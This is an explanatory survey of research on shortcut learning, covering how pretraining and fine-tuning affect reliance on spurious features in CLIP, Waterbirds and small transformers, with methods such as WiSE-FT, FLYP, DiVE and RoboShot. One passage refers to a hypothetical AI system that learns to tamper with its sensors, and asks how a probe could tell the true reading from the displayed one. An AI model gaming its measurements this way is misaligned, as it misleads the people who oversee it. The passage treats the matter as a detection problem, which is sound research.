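Cohen-Wang and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that pretraining can help with extrapolation but not with biases in the dataset. A shortcut is a bias in the dataset, but the biased datasets in their experiments were only partly confounded. Fully confounded data contain no conflict cases, so a shift toward such cases is out-of-support and requires extrapolation. This suggests that pretraining has the most influence on splintering when the training data are fully confounded, as in HappyFaces, and the least when they contain conflict cases that favor the shortcut.

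The team did not test this inference directly, but one of its results is consistent with it. When the share of training images with a class-specific tint was 90% instead of 50%, the pretrained models' effective robustness rose above its usual level near zero. The researchers suggest that the shift is nearly out-of-support with so few exceptions, and that pretrained models learn more from the exceptions that remain, as others have found with rare counterexamples in text.

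A stronger influence from pretraining doesn't necessarily improve the result. In the factory example, fine-tuning preserves a pretrained model's reliance on color just as much as it would preserve a reliance on shape. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention a real case from earlier work. A model pretrained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, remained highly sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on a dataset without that class. A model trained from scratch on the second dataset was not particularly sensitive to them.

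Pretraining can also favor a shortcut when the final layer, which developers often replace for a new task, starts with no preference. Suppose a pretrained network represents color as ±2 and shape as ±1. Logistic regression on these features, trained from zero weights on the fully confounded objects, gives color a weight of 0.88 and shape a weight of 0.44. Color then adds 1.76 to the score of a red cube and shape adds 0.44. A blue cube scores −1.76 + 0.44 = −1.32, so the classifier follows color. The CLIP model that learned brightness instead of tanks may have done so for this reason, if CLIP represents brightness more strongly than tanks, but nobody has reported measuring that. If the data include enough conflict cases, the difference in strength eventually stops mattering, because training can adjust the weights to compensate.

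### Networks that change their own features

Full fine-tuning can change a deep network's features, whereas logistic regression keeps its features fixed. Learning to classify red cubes may alter features that the network also uses for blue cubes, so no part of the pretrained model is certain to stay the same. The theorem also leaves out simplicity bias. When its weights start at zero, logistic regression divides the weight equally between two features of equal strength, whereas a deep network trained from scratch usually relies more on the simpler one. A linear classifier is also unusually easy to correct. Adding colorless cubes and eggs to the factory data would determine its weight for shape separately, even though they aren't conflict cases. A deep network could instead learn one rule for colorless objects and keep using color for the rest.

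Fine-tuning behaves almost like training a linear model under some conditions, which *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) works out for language models. In this approximation, an input's features are the gradient of the model's output at the pretrained weights, which lists how much a small change in each weight would alter the output. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model can keep fine-tuning close to this linear behavior. The argument about untouched weights should roughly apply to models fine-tuned this way, but not to models whose features change a lot.

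*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to *diagonal linear networks*, which are among the simplest networks that learn features. Each feature passes through two weights in a row, and its coefficient is their product. The paper finds that the scale of the weights before training determines whether pretraining matters. If these initial weights are large enough, fine-tuning on two features that always agree divides the total coefficient equally between them, whatever the network learned before. In another limit, fine-tuning chooses the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, after dividing each square by the size of that feature's pretrained coefficient. If pretraining had made shape's coefficient three times as large as color's, shape would then get three-quarters of the total.

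Anguita and colleagues tested the effect of the same scales on a real image network, which they pretrained on 98 classes of small pictures and fine-tuned on two others. As the theory predicted, scaling up all the network's weights made it generalize worse after fine-tuning. The test measured ordinary accuracy on the new classes and included no conflict cases, so it supports the mechanism more than any claim about shortcuts.

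*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a version of the network in which pretraining influences fine-tuning through which features the pretrained model uses and whether they count for or against a label. Among solutions that fit the data, training penalizes adding a new feature but not reusing an old one with the same sign. The sizes of the old coefficients don't matter, whereas in logistic regression, starting at (4, 0) leads to different weights than starting at (2, 0). As a result, the network needs fewer examples to find the right features if pretraining already supplies most of them. But training doesn't penalize reusing an irrelevant pretrained feature either, and the paper's guarantees allow such a feature to remain. The paper assumes statistically independent features, so its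 theory is about having too few examples, and applying it to confounded features goes beyond what it covers.

### Evidence from language models

Studies of language models broadly support both parts of this account, though few are designed around conflict cases. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds each. It measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an answer toward it. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no grouping, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028.

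Both numbers are low, and OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining data. But the team found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) also reports that biases appear early in pretraining and then level off. One likely reason is that instruction datasets seldom address anchoring directly, so training on them doesn't change the model's existing tendency.

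The fine-tuning data have more effect when they contain a strong shortcut. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared spurious correlations of 10% and 90% on tasks such as mathematics and instruction following. The models often, but not always, did worse with the stronger correlation. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes language models that reproduce an incidental property of their fine-tuning data even on inputs unlike any they were fine-tuned on.

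Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, ran the closest test of how the starting point affects fine-tuning in a deep network. They pretrained 278 small transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in the random seed used for pretraining. They then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines joining cities. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions mixed cities from the two groups, so the fine-tuning examples did not determine how the model should answer them.

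All the models finished pretraining with losses within a 5% band, and the median model scored 0.89 on new questions of the familiar kind. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 models reached 0.30. For most of the models the researchers retested, the random seed of the fine-tuning run mattered much less than the choice of pretrained model. To find the cause, they changed the internal representation directly. Giving a model the true coordinates of each city raised its accuracy from 0.17 to 0.90, but shuffled coordinates had no effect. Copying the representation of one of the best models into two poor ones raised their accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27, but training a poor model to imitate the good one's outputs did not help.

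The copying also worked in Pythia, a family of small language models, on questions that require combining two facts. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) reports that fine-tuning generalizes better when it builds on relations that a linear probe can already read in the pretrained model.

A developer can't tell from the usual measurements which kind of starting point a model has. Pretraining loss and accuracy on the familiar questions were both weak predictors, and Yang and Park could not find any property of the representation that reliably identified the good models in advance. They also pretrained some models on statements that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. None of these models learned to answer the mixed questions, and fine-tuning on the missing relations did not fix this, so later data may not make up for a gap in pretraining.

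All of these models are tiny by the standards of 2026, and Yang and Park don't know whether the pattern holds at larger scales. Their transformers also behaved differently from the logistic regression in the theorem, where fine-tuning leaves unchanged whatever the data don't touch. Ordinary fine-tuning often reshaped the transformers' pretrained representation even though the new task did not require it, and the models that generalized best tended to be those whose weights changed least.

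## Does fine-tuning keep the concepts learned in pretraining?

Fine-tuning keeps much of what a model learned in pretraining, but it often damages features that the new task doesn't use, as it did in Yang and Park's transformers. It does similar damage to CLIP, and newer training methods prevent most of this damage on the usual tests.

If a model gets a conflict case wrong, fine-tuning may have damaged the intended feature, or the model's last layer may give an intact feature too little weight. Developers can prevent the damage by protecting the pretrained representation during training. If the feature is intact, a small set of well-chosen examples may be enough to correct the model afterward.

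### How fine-tuning distorts features

Developers usually add a new output layer for a new task, with weights that start at zero or at random values. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyzed how training this layer and the features together can go wrong.

The factory of red cubes and blue eggs can illustrate their argument. The data are again fully confounded, with only red cubes and blue eggs, whose (shape, color) values are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Suppose pretraining produced one feature that measures shape and ignores color, so its weights for shape and color are (1, 0). The network multiplies this feature by an output weight v, and it should output 1 for a cube and −1 for an egg.

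On each example, gradient descent changes v in proportion to the feature's value, and the feature's weights in proportion to v times the input. As in the logistic regression example, the shape and color weights always change by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at 1. This difference is the feature's value for a blue cube, (1, −1), so the network's output on a blue cube always equals v.

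A linear probe leaves the feature alone and arrives at v = 1, which is correct for every object. The result of full fine-tuning depends on where v starts. With squared error and very small steps, it works out as follows:

| Starting v | Final v | Final feature weights (shape, color) | Answer on a red cube | Answer on a blue cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (from a linear probe) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
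| 0 | 0.71 | (1.21, 0.21) | 1 | 0.71 |
| −1 | −1 | (0, −1) | 1 | −1 |

In the second row, training enlarges the feature's value for the objects in the data, so a smaller v is enough for them but too small for the blue cube. In the third row, v starts with the wrong sign, and training corrects for this by turning a perfect shape feature into a color feature, so the network ends up classifying by color.

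Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for networks with two linear layers. If the pretrained features are perfect and the training data are varied enough to determine the output layer, a linear probe makes no errors on unfamiliar inputs. Full fine-tuning from a random output layer does make errors on them, however small the steps are and whenever training stops. The remedy they propose is to train a linear probe first and then fine-tune the whole network from there. They compared the three approaches on ten distribution shifts:

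| Method | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

In one of these shifts, the training images of bears showed black bears and sloth bears, while the test images showed brown bears and polar bears. In another, the training satellite images came from North America and the test images came from Africa and Europe. The linear probe beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were test sets designed to closely resemble the original data.

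The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence from these accuracies. In the dataset with the bears, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that familiar images' features will move more, but in its linear model the features for unfamiliar directions don't change at all. Probing first made both distances nearly 20 times smaller, so it may help mainly by making fine-tuning change the features less overall.

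Protecting the pretrained representation also helps only if that representation is good. When the team used a weaker pretrained network on the same animals, full fine-tuning beat the linear probe on unfamiliar images, 71% to 66%. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, found a larger reversal with a network pretrained on ImageNet. After training on photographs, full fine-tuning averaged 34.5% on sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art, while the linear probe averaged 26.6%.

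### Staying close to the pretrained model

CLIP loses robustness even when fine-tuning starts from its zero-shot classifier, which already gives sensible answers, so a random output layer can't be the whole explanation. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a large CLIP model this way on ImageNet. Its accuracy rose from 76.6% to 86.2% on ImageNet but fell from 73.4% to 68.6% on average across five ImageNet variants, including sketches and renditions.

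Their method, WiSE-FT, averages each weight of the model before and after fine-tuning:

final weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after.

An α of 0 gives the original model and an α of 1 gives the fine-tuned one. At α = 0.5, the averaged model reached 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the variants, beating both the original and the fine-tuned model on both measures. Because it is a single network, it takes no more compute to run than either of them.

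This is surprising because averaging two networks trained separately from scratch usually gives one that does no better than guessing. But the fine-tuned model started from the pretrained weights, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the two sets of weights. They don't have a full explanation. When fine-tuning changes only the output layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. In that case, the zero-shot model tended to be more confident on the shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ordinary ones, so each had more influence where it was more accurate.

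The team also found that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how much accuracy fine-tuning loses under distribution shift. Models fine-tuned with two different learning rates differed by only 0.3 percentage points on ImageNet, but by as much as 8 points under shift. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same weight averaging to language models to restore the variety of answers that fine-tuning reduces.

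FLYP, short for "finetune like you pretrain", keeps CLIP's original training task. It turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a lemon" and continues to train both the image network and the text network to match images with captions. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, compared it with the other methods on a smaller CLIP model:

| Method | ImageNet | Average of five variants |
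|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3% | 58.7% |
| Linear probe | 79.9% | 57.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.4% | 54.8% |
| Full fine-tuning, with weight averaging | 82.5% | 61.3% |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | 81.8% | 60.5% |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.2% |
| FLYP, with weight averaging | 82.9% | 63.2% |

Nobody knows exactly why FLYP works. Goyal and colleagues got worse results when they switched to an ordinary classification loss but still used the captions and updated both networks. Freezing the text network also made them worse. FLYP treats two images of the same class as a mismatch if they occur in the same batch. When Goyal and colleagues corrected this apparent flaw, accuracy fell by 1.3% on a medical dataset with two classes.

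### Newer methods and how much they save

Most later work on robust fine-tuning builds on these three methods or compares itself with them. The ImageNet variants show familiar classes in unfamiliar forms, so they don't reveal what happens to concepts that ImageNet leaves out. Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, therefore added ten other datasets, covering subjects such as flower species, aircraft models and land types in satellite images. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and then tested it zero-shot on the ten datasets:

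| Method | ImageNet | Five variants | Ten other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 68.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3% | 54.9% | 35.7% |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | 81.7% | 60.3% | 51.0% |
| FLYP | 82.2% | 59.5% | 49.5% |
| Difference Vector Equalization | 82.5% | 63.2% | 63.7% |

Full fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 30 points across the ten datasets. On the flowers dataset, accuracy fell from 71% to 16%. FLYP prevented a little under half of the average drop, and the new method prevented about 92% of it.

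Difference Vector Equalization, or DiVE, adds a constraint to FLYP. During fine-tuning, it runs a reference collection of three million captioned web images through the model. For each image and caption, it subtracts the original model's list of numbers from the current model's list, which gives a vector showing how fine-tuning has moved that item. A penalty pushes these vectors to be equal, so the collection can shift as a whole while its members keep their relative positions. A stricter method that tries to hold every image in place averaged only 54.4% on the ten datasets. DiVE's protection depends on the reference collection, and its average was 55.2% with a collection of 8,000 images.

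The drop under full fine-tuning may overstate how much the model forgot. Full fine-tuning changes CLIP's image network but not its text network, so the image features might still separate the flower species but no longer match the text features for their names. A linear probe trained on flowers could test whether the image features still separate the species.

The size of the loss also depends heavily on the model and the training recipe. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned another CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on eight other datasets, seven of which Suzuki and colleagues had also used. Full fine-tuning lowered the model's average score on those eight by only about 2 points, from 59.3% to 57.2%.

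GRACE, the method Chopra and colleagues propose, is also meant to make the model resist attacks that alter an image slightly to cause a mistake. It trains a small set of added weights, disturbs them during training so that the solution doesn't depend on their exact values, and keeps the features of normal and attacked images similar. The model fine-tuned with GRACE classified 25.4% of attacked ImageNet images correctly, compared with 0% for the original CLIP and the fully fine-tuned model.

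GRACE preserves much less of what CLIP learned in pretraining. Its reported average of 57.0% on unfamiliar data is almost the same as the original CLIP's 57.4%, but it combines the eight other datasets with three ImageNet variants. On the variants alone, GRACE scored 54.4%, below both the original CLIP (55.6%) and full fine-tuning (56.0%). On two sets of difficult photographs, GRACE averaged 22.7%, compared with 35.3% for the original CLIP, 25.8% for full fine-tuning, and 36.2% for WiSE-FT, a method almost five years older than GRACE.

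Huang and colleagues' method, DiGraP, controls the training steps instead. In each layer, it checks whether the next step would move the weights further from their pretrained values, and if so, it removes some of that movement. It learns how much to remove during training. On sketches, paintings and other styles, it averaged 38.0% accuracy, compared with 34.5% for full fine-tuning and 36.8% for probing before fine-tuning. The pretrained network couldn't classify these images before fine-tuning, so there is no original accuracy from which to calculate a drop.

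The main tests of DiVE and GRACE cover new styles, new tasks and attacks. They don't include fine-tuning data with a known shortcut, so they provide little evidence about which feature the model would use on conflict cases.

### When the feature is intact but unused

A network can classify birds by their backgrounds and still represent the birds well. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed this by fine-tuning networks pretrained on ImageNet on different versions of Waterbirds. They tested each network on birds in front of land or water, and again on the same kinds of birds against plain gray:

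| Share of training images with the typical background | Worst-group accuracy, land or water | Worst-group accuracy, plain gray |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row, trained on fully confounded data, misclassified most of its worst group. When the backgrounds were removed, it did almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. It could evidently recognize the birds, but a misleading background had more influence on its predictions.

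As a remedy, the team discarded the last layer and trained a new one on a small set in which every combination of bird and background is equally common, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on the standard Waterbirds data. It rose from 46.9% to 88.3% on hair color in CelebA, where the worst group is usually blond men. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on both datasets because the shortcut helps with typical images.

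Retraining the last layer also helped BERT, an early language model, though less. Its worst-group accuracy at detecting toxic comments rose from 55.6% to 70.1%. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov et al., 2022) used last-layer retraining to compare features from different training methods on several such problems. Features from ordinary training were about as good as those from methods designed to resist shortcuts, such as group DRO, which puts extra weight on the groups where the model does worst. This suggests that the trouble in these problems was mostly in how the last layer used the features.

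Last-layer retraining requires the developer to know what the shortcut is and to have labeled conflict cases. To balance the bird images, someone has to label each image's background as well as its bird. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all competing methods use such labels too, at least to choose their settings. With fully confounded data, such as the labeled images in HappyFaces, a developer would first have to find or make some conflict cases, which requires having noticed the shortcut.

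Sometimes the earlier layers also fail to learn the intended feature well. In another experiment, the team trained small networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit always matched the vehicle, the networks relied on the digit, and even a new last layer trained on balanced data could not reliably identify the vehicle. Retraining the last layer did work when the digit and vehicle were mismatched in 1% of the original training images. It also worked with fully confounded data when the lower picture was simpler, such as another digit or an item of clothing. The Waterbirds networks had an advantage because ImageNet contains many birds, so they could probably recognize birds before they were trained on the confounded data.

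Relying on texture instead of shape is a more realistic failure. On images where an object's shape and texture suggest different classes, an ordinary ImageNet network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%. The original features contained some information about shape, but apparently not enough for a new last layer to classify by shape most of the time.

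### What a readable concept guarantees

If a linear probe can detect a concept in a model's features, a simple classifier trained on those features can apply the concept to inputs like those used to test the probe. Developers then need far less data to teach the model the concept than if it had to learn new features. In the Waterbirds experiments, training such a classifier corrected most of the errors.

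Even if a pretrained model has learned a concept, fine-tuning won't necessarily make the model use it. If a probe trained on HappyFaces relies on the printed word, full fine-tuning initialized from that probe starts with the same shortcut. Weight averaging would move the model back toward zero-shot CLIP, but this helps only if zero-shot CLIP uses the intended feature, which is doubtful on HappyFaces because written words easily mislead CLIP. Further fine-tuning may also make a concept that is now readable less accessible, as the results on flowers suggest.

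A probe may also find a different concept from the one the developer intended. Suppose a developer trains a probe to read the atmospheric carbon dioxide level from the features of the system in Franklin and colleagues' example, using data from before the system learned to tamper with the sensors. The probe could fit those data perfectly by reading the system's representation of the sensor display instead. To tell which one it reads, the developer needs cases where the displayed level differs from the actual level, and an independent measurement of the actual level in each case.

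## Can a written description tell a vision model which concept is meant?

A written description can specify parts of the intended concept that labels leave open. It often improves accuracy on conflict cases but rarely removes the shortcut. On Waterbirds, zero-shot CLIP models usually classify 27% to 45% of their worst group correctly. Methods that correct CLIP with further descriptions have mostly raised this to between 45% and 74%, though a few attempts lowered it.

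Researchers made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of land or water. In the fully confounded version, every image labeled 0 shows a landbird on land and every image labeled 1 shows a waterbird on water. As with HappyFaces, the labels also fit a second task, which here is telling land from water. If the label 0 is replaced with "a photo of a landbird", a human reader knows that the task is to classify the bird. CLIP can also identify the intended task, provided that the captions it learned from described such birds in many different places. But most web photographs of ducks presumably show water too, so CLIP can learn to associate the word "duck" with water as well as with the bird.

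### Choosing the closest description

Zero-shot classification uses descriptions in the simplest way. CLIP picks the class whose description has the list of numbers, or *embedding*, closest to the image's. If we picture each embedding as an arrow, the *cosine similarity* of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Feature Eraser*, give the probability of class k as

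P(k) = exp(cos(image, text k)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(image, text j)/τ).

The constant τ affects only how confident the probabilities are, so the class with the highest cosine similarity always wins.

The descriptions contain some of the shortcut. In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) compared CLIP's embeddings of the two bird descriptions with its embeddings of sentences about backgrounds. The landbird description had a similarity of 0.75 to land and 0.66 to water, while the waterbird description had 0.65 to land and 0.70 to water. The sea in an image of a landbird therefore adds to the image's similarity score for "waterbird".

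Ma and colleagues tested whether CLIP recognizes an object once the background is removed. They generated pictures of crabs and spiders, including spiders on beaches, which CLIP classified correctly only 42% of the time. After they removed the backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose to 90%. On Waterbirds, removing the backgrounds raised it only from 40% to 52%. CLIP can evidently recognize spiders but is much less reliable at telling which birds count as landbirds, so the background explains only part of its errors on Waterbirds.

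### Removing a named shortcut

If the embedding of "waterbird" contains some water, a developer can try to take the water out. Chuang and colleagues first describe the shortcut in sentences such as "This is a land background" and "This is a picture of an ocean", and put the embeddings of these sentences in the columns of a matrix A. They then multiply each class description's embedding by

P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ,

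where I is the identity matrix. This removes whatever part of the embedding lies along the shortcut directions. With a single direction a, it turns an embedding z into z − (z·a / a·a)a.

With CLIP's ResNet-50, the projection alone raised worst-group accuracy from 39.6% to 48.1% on Waterbirds but lowered it from 75.9% to 61.4% on hair color in CelebA. A few sentences describe a shortcut only roughly, so the projection can miss part of the shortcut and remove some information about the class.

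Chuang and colleagues therefore added pairs of descriptions that differ only in the shortcut, such as a landbird with a land background and a landbird with a water background. They look for a matrix that stays close to P₀ but maps the two members of each pair to nearly the same place. The solution is

P\* = P₀ (I + (λ/|S|) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹,

where S is the set of pairs, zᵢ and zⱼ are the embeddings of one pair, and λ sets how strongly the pairs count. Suppose there is one pair, its members are 0.1 apart, and λ is 1,000, the value the team used. The second factor then shrinks anything along the line between them to 1/(1 + 1,000 × 0.1²), or one-eleventh of its size.

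The method requires no images at all. Chuang and colleagues compared it on Waterbirds with methods trained on labeled images:

| Method | Worst group, ResNet-50 | Average, ResNet-50 | Worst group, ViT-L/14 | Average, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the training labels | 7.9% | 93.5% | 65.9% | 97.6% |
| Zero-shot descriptions | 39.6% | 77.3% | 45.3% | 84.4% |
| Descriptions with calibrated removal | 74.0% | 78.7% | 68.8% | 84.5% |
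| Contrastive adapter, trained on labeled images | 83.7% | 89.4% | 86.9% | 96.2% |

With the smaller network, plain descriptions handle conflict cases far better than a linear probe trained on thousands of labels. With the larger network, the probe does better, perhaps because that network's features make the few conflict cases in the training data more useful. Calibrated removal beats both with either network, but a method that can learn from labeled images still does best.

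The pairs have to mention the birds. When the pairs described only the backgrounds, the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 74.0% to 57.5%.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, instead remove the shortcut from the image's embedding. The user doesn't have to name the shortcut, because their method, RoboShot, prompts a language model for the spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds. This produces phrases such as "water background" and "land background", and the difference between their embeddings gives a harmful direction. A prompt about the birds' true characteristics produces phrases such as "long beak" and "short beak", which RoboShot uses to get a helpful direction. It then removes the image embedding's component along the harmful direction and doubles the component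 along the helpful one.

Adila and colleagues illustrate this with an image of a landbird over water. Suppose an embedding has only two coordinates. The first is positive for water and negative for land, and the second is positive for landbirds and negative for waterbirds. The image's embedding is (0.7, 0.3), the description "waterbird" is (0.4, −0.6) and "landbird" is (−0.4, 0.6). The score for "waterbird" is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10, and the score for "landbird" is −0.10, so the classifier labels the landbird a waterbird.

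Suppose the language model's phrases give the harmful direction v = (0.9, 0.1), which is mostly water but slightly contaminated with landbird. The image's product with v is 0.66 and v's product with itself is 0.82, so RoboShot subtracts about 0.80 times v. The helpful direction is (0.1, 0.9). The last row of the table shows what would happen with a worse harmful direction, (0.6, 0.4):

| Step | Image embedding (water, landbird) | Score for "waterbird" | Score for "landbird" |
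|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | (0.70, 0.30) | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| After removing (0.9, 0.1) | (−0.02, 0.22) | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| After also boosting (0.1, 0.9) | (0.00, 0.43) | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| After removing (0.6, 0.4) instead | (0.08, −0.12) | 0.10 | −0.10 |

A slightly inaccurate description still corrects the error. The more inaccurate description removes most of the water but also removes more "landbird" than the image contained, and the classifier is as wrong as before.

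Both outcomes occur in practice. Adila and colleagues tested four pretrained models on Waterbirds. They also tried the obvious alternative of putting the background into the class descriptions, as in "landbird with water background":

| Model | Worst group, zero-shot | Worst group, background in the descriptions | Worst group, RoboShot | Average, zero-shot | Average, RoboShot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
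| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9% | 43.5% | 54.4% | 80.7% | 82.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3% | 10.4% | 45.2% | 88.7% | 79.9% |
| AltCLIP | 35.8% | 29.4% | 54.8% | 90.1% | 78.5% |
| ALIGN | 50.3% | 5.8% | 41.0% | 72.0% | 50.9% |

Describing the background helped one model and hurt the other three, so mentioning a shortcut does not reliably make a model ignore it. RoboShot raised worst-group accuracy for three models but lowered it for ALIGN, and average accuracy fell by more than 8 points for every model except the smaller CLIP. Most of the smaller CLIP's improvement came from removing the harmful direction, which by itself raised its worst-group accuracy to 50.4%. The quality of the phrases also mattered, as the smaller CLIP reached 54.4% with ChatGPT's phrases but between 32.4% and 39.9% with phrases from three weaker language models.

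The wording of a description can determine whether removing it helps or hurts a model. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations*, a 2024 paper, removed a description of each image's background from a CLIP model whose worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.7%. That accuracy fell to 17.5% when the descriptions were general, naming just land or a body of water, and rose to 46.6% when they were specific, naming an ocean, a lake, a forest or a bamboo forest. Removing the embedding of the actual background picture instead raised it to 55.5%, which suggests that even the specific descriptions missed some of what caused CLIP's errors.

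More recent methods try to depend less on a single direction. Ma and colleagues' method uses an image-segmentation program to isolate the background of each test image. It then adjusts the numbers that represent the words "a photo of a" until CLIP, shown only the background, gives both classes equal probability. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 40.0% to 65.3%, compared with 52.3% for RoboShot on the same model. *PRISM* (2025) uses a language model to guide the projection. *BiPrompt* (2026) corrects both the image and the text side, and reports the highest worst-group accuracy of the methods it compares on Waterbirds and two similar datasets.

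### Directing training toward the named object

CLIP may know too little about landbirds to classify them, yet still be able to find a bird in a picture. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, use it only for that. Their method, GALS, gives CLIP the phrases "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird" and computes which parts of each training image make it match them. The result is a map A with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. They then train an ordinary classifier, pretrained on ImageNet, with an extra penalty:

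loss = classification loss + λ Σ |g(p)| × (1 − A(p)).

Here g(p) measures how much a small change in pixel p would alter the classifier's output, and the sum runs over all pixels. If A is 0.9 on the bird and 0.1 on the sea, the penalty for being sensitive to a sea pixel is nine times the penalty for being equally sensitive to a bird pixel. The classifier can still learn which details distinguish the two kinds of bird, and it needs CLIP only during training.

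GALS beat the next best method on the worst group by 2.9 points on Waterbirds with 5% conflict cases and by 15 points on fully confounded Waterbirds. This fits Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that outside knowledge had the most influence when the training data did not determine which concept was meant.

Petryk and colleagues then used the same fully confounded images to train a background classifier, changing the phrases to "nature scene", "outdoor scene" and "landscape". An unguided network classified 72.9% of its worst group correctly, and the guided one 80.2%. So the same pictures and labels can yield a better bird classifier or a better background classifier depending on the words. However, the team also relabeled the validation images for the new task. These images included conflict cases, and developers use validation images to choose training settings.

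GALS works only if the shortcut and the intended feature occupy different pixels. It should work on HappyFaces, where the letters and the mouth are mostly in separate places. It could not have fixed the tank detector that learned brightness, because a bright day also lights up the tank. As an example of this limitation, Petryk and colleagues describe a classifier that should judge a person's age but has learned to use race.

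Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, ask whether it helps to name the parts of an object as well. First, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, lists visible features for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. A segmentation program then searches 30 images per class, and the researchers keep the features it finds in at least 15% of them. This left 1,852 concepts for 500 ImageNet classes. Finally, they fine-tune an ImageNet classifier on just 1,500 images, three from each class.

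During this fine-tuning, a relevance map Φ records how much each image patch contributed to the prediction. One term of the loss averages −log Φ over the patches that show a listed concept, so it falls as their relevance rises. Another averages −log(1 − Φ) over all other patches, so it falls as their relevance decreases. A third term reinforces the class the model already predicts, because without it the relevance maps improve but accuracy drops.

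For one of the classifiers, a ViT-B, the team compared these masks with masks that cover the whole object:

| Test set | Before fine-tuning | Whole-object masks | Concept masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.5% | 80.3% | 82.6% |
| ImageNetV2 | 71.1% | 70.8% | 71.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 16.1% | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| ObjectNet | 35.1% | 41.7% | 42.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 33.8% | 36.0% | 36.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.5% | 36.0% | 36.3% |
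| Objects moved within the image | 33.4% | 38.1% | 38.6% |
| Objects rotated | 39.2% | 46.3% | 46.8% |
| Objects resized | 55.7% | 61.4% | 61.9% |

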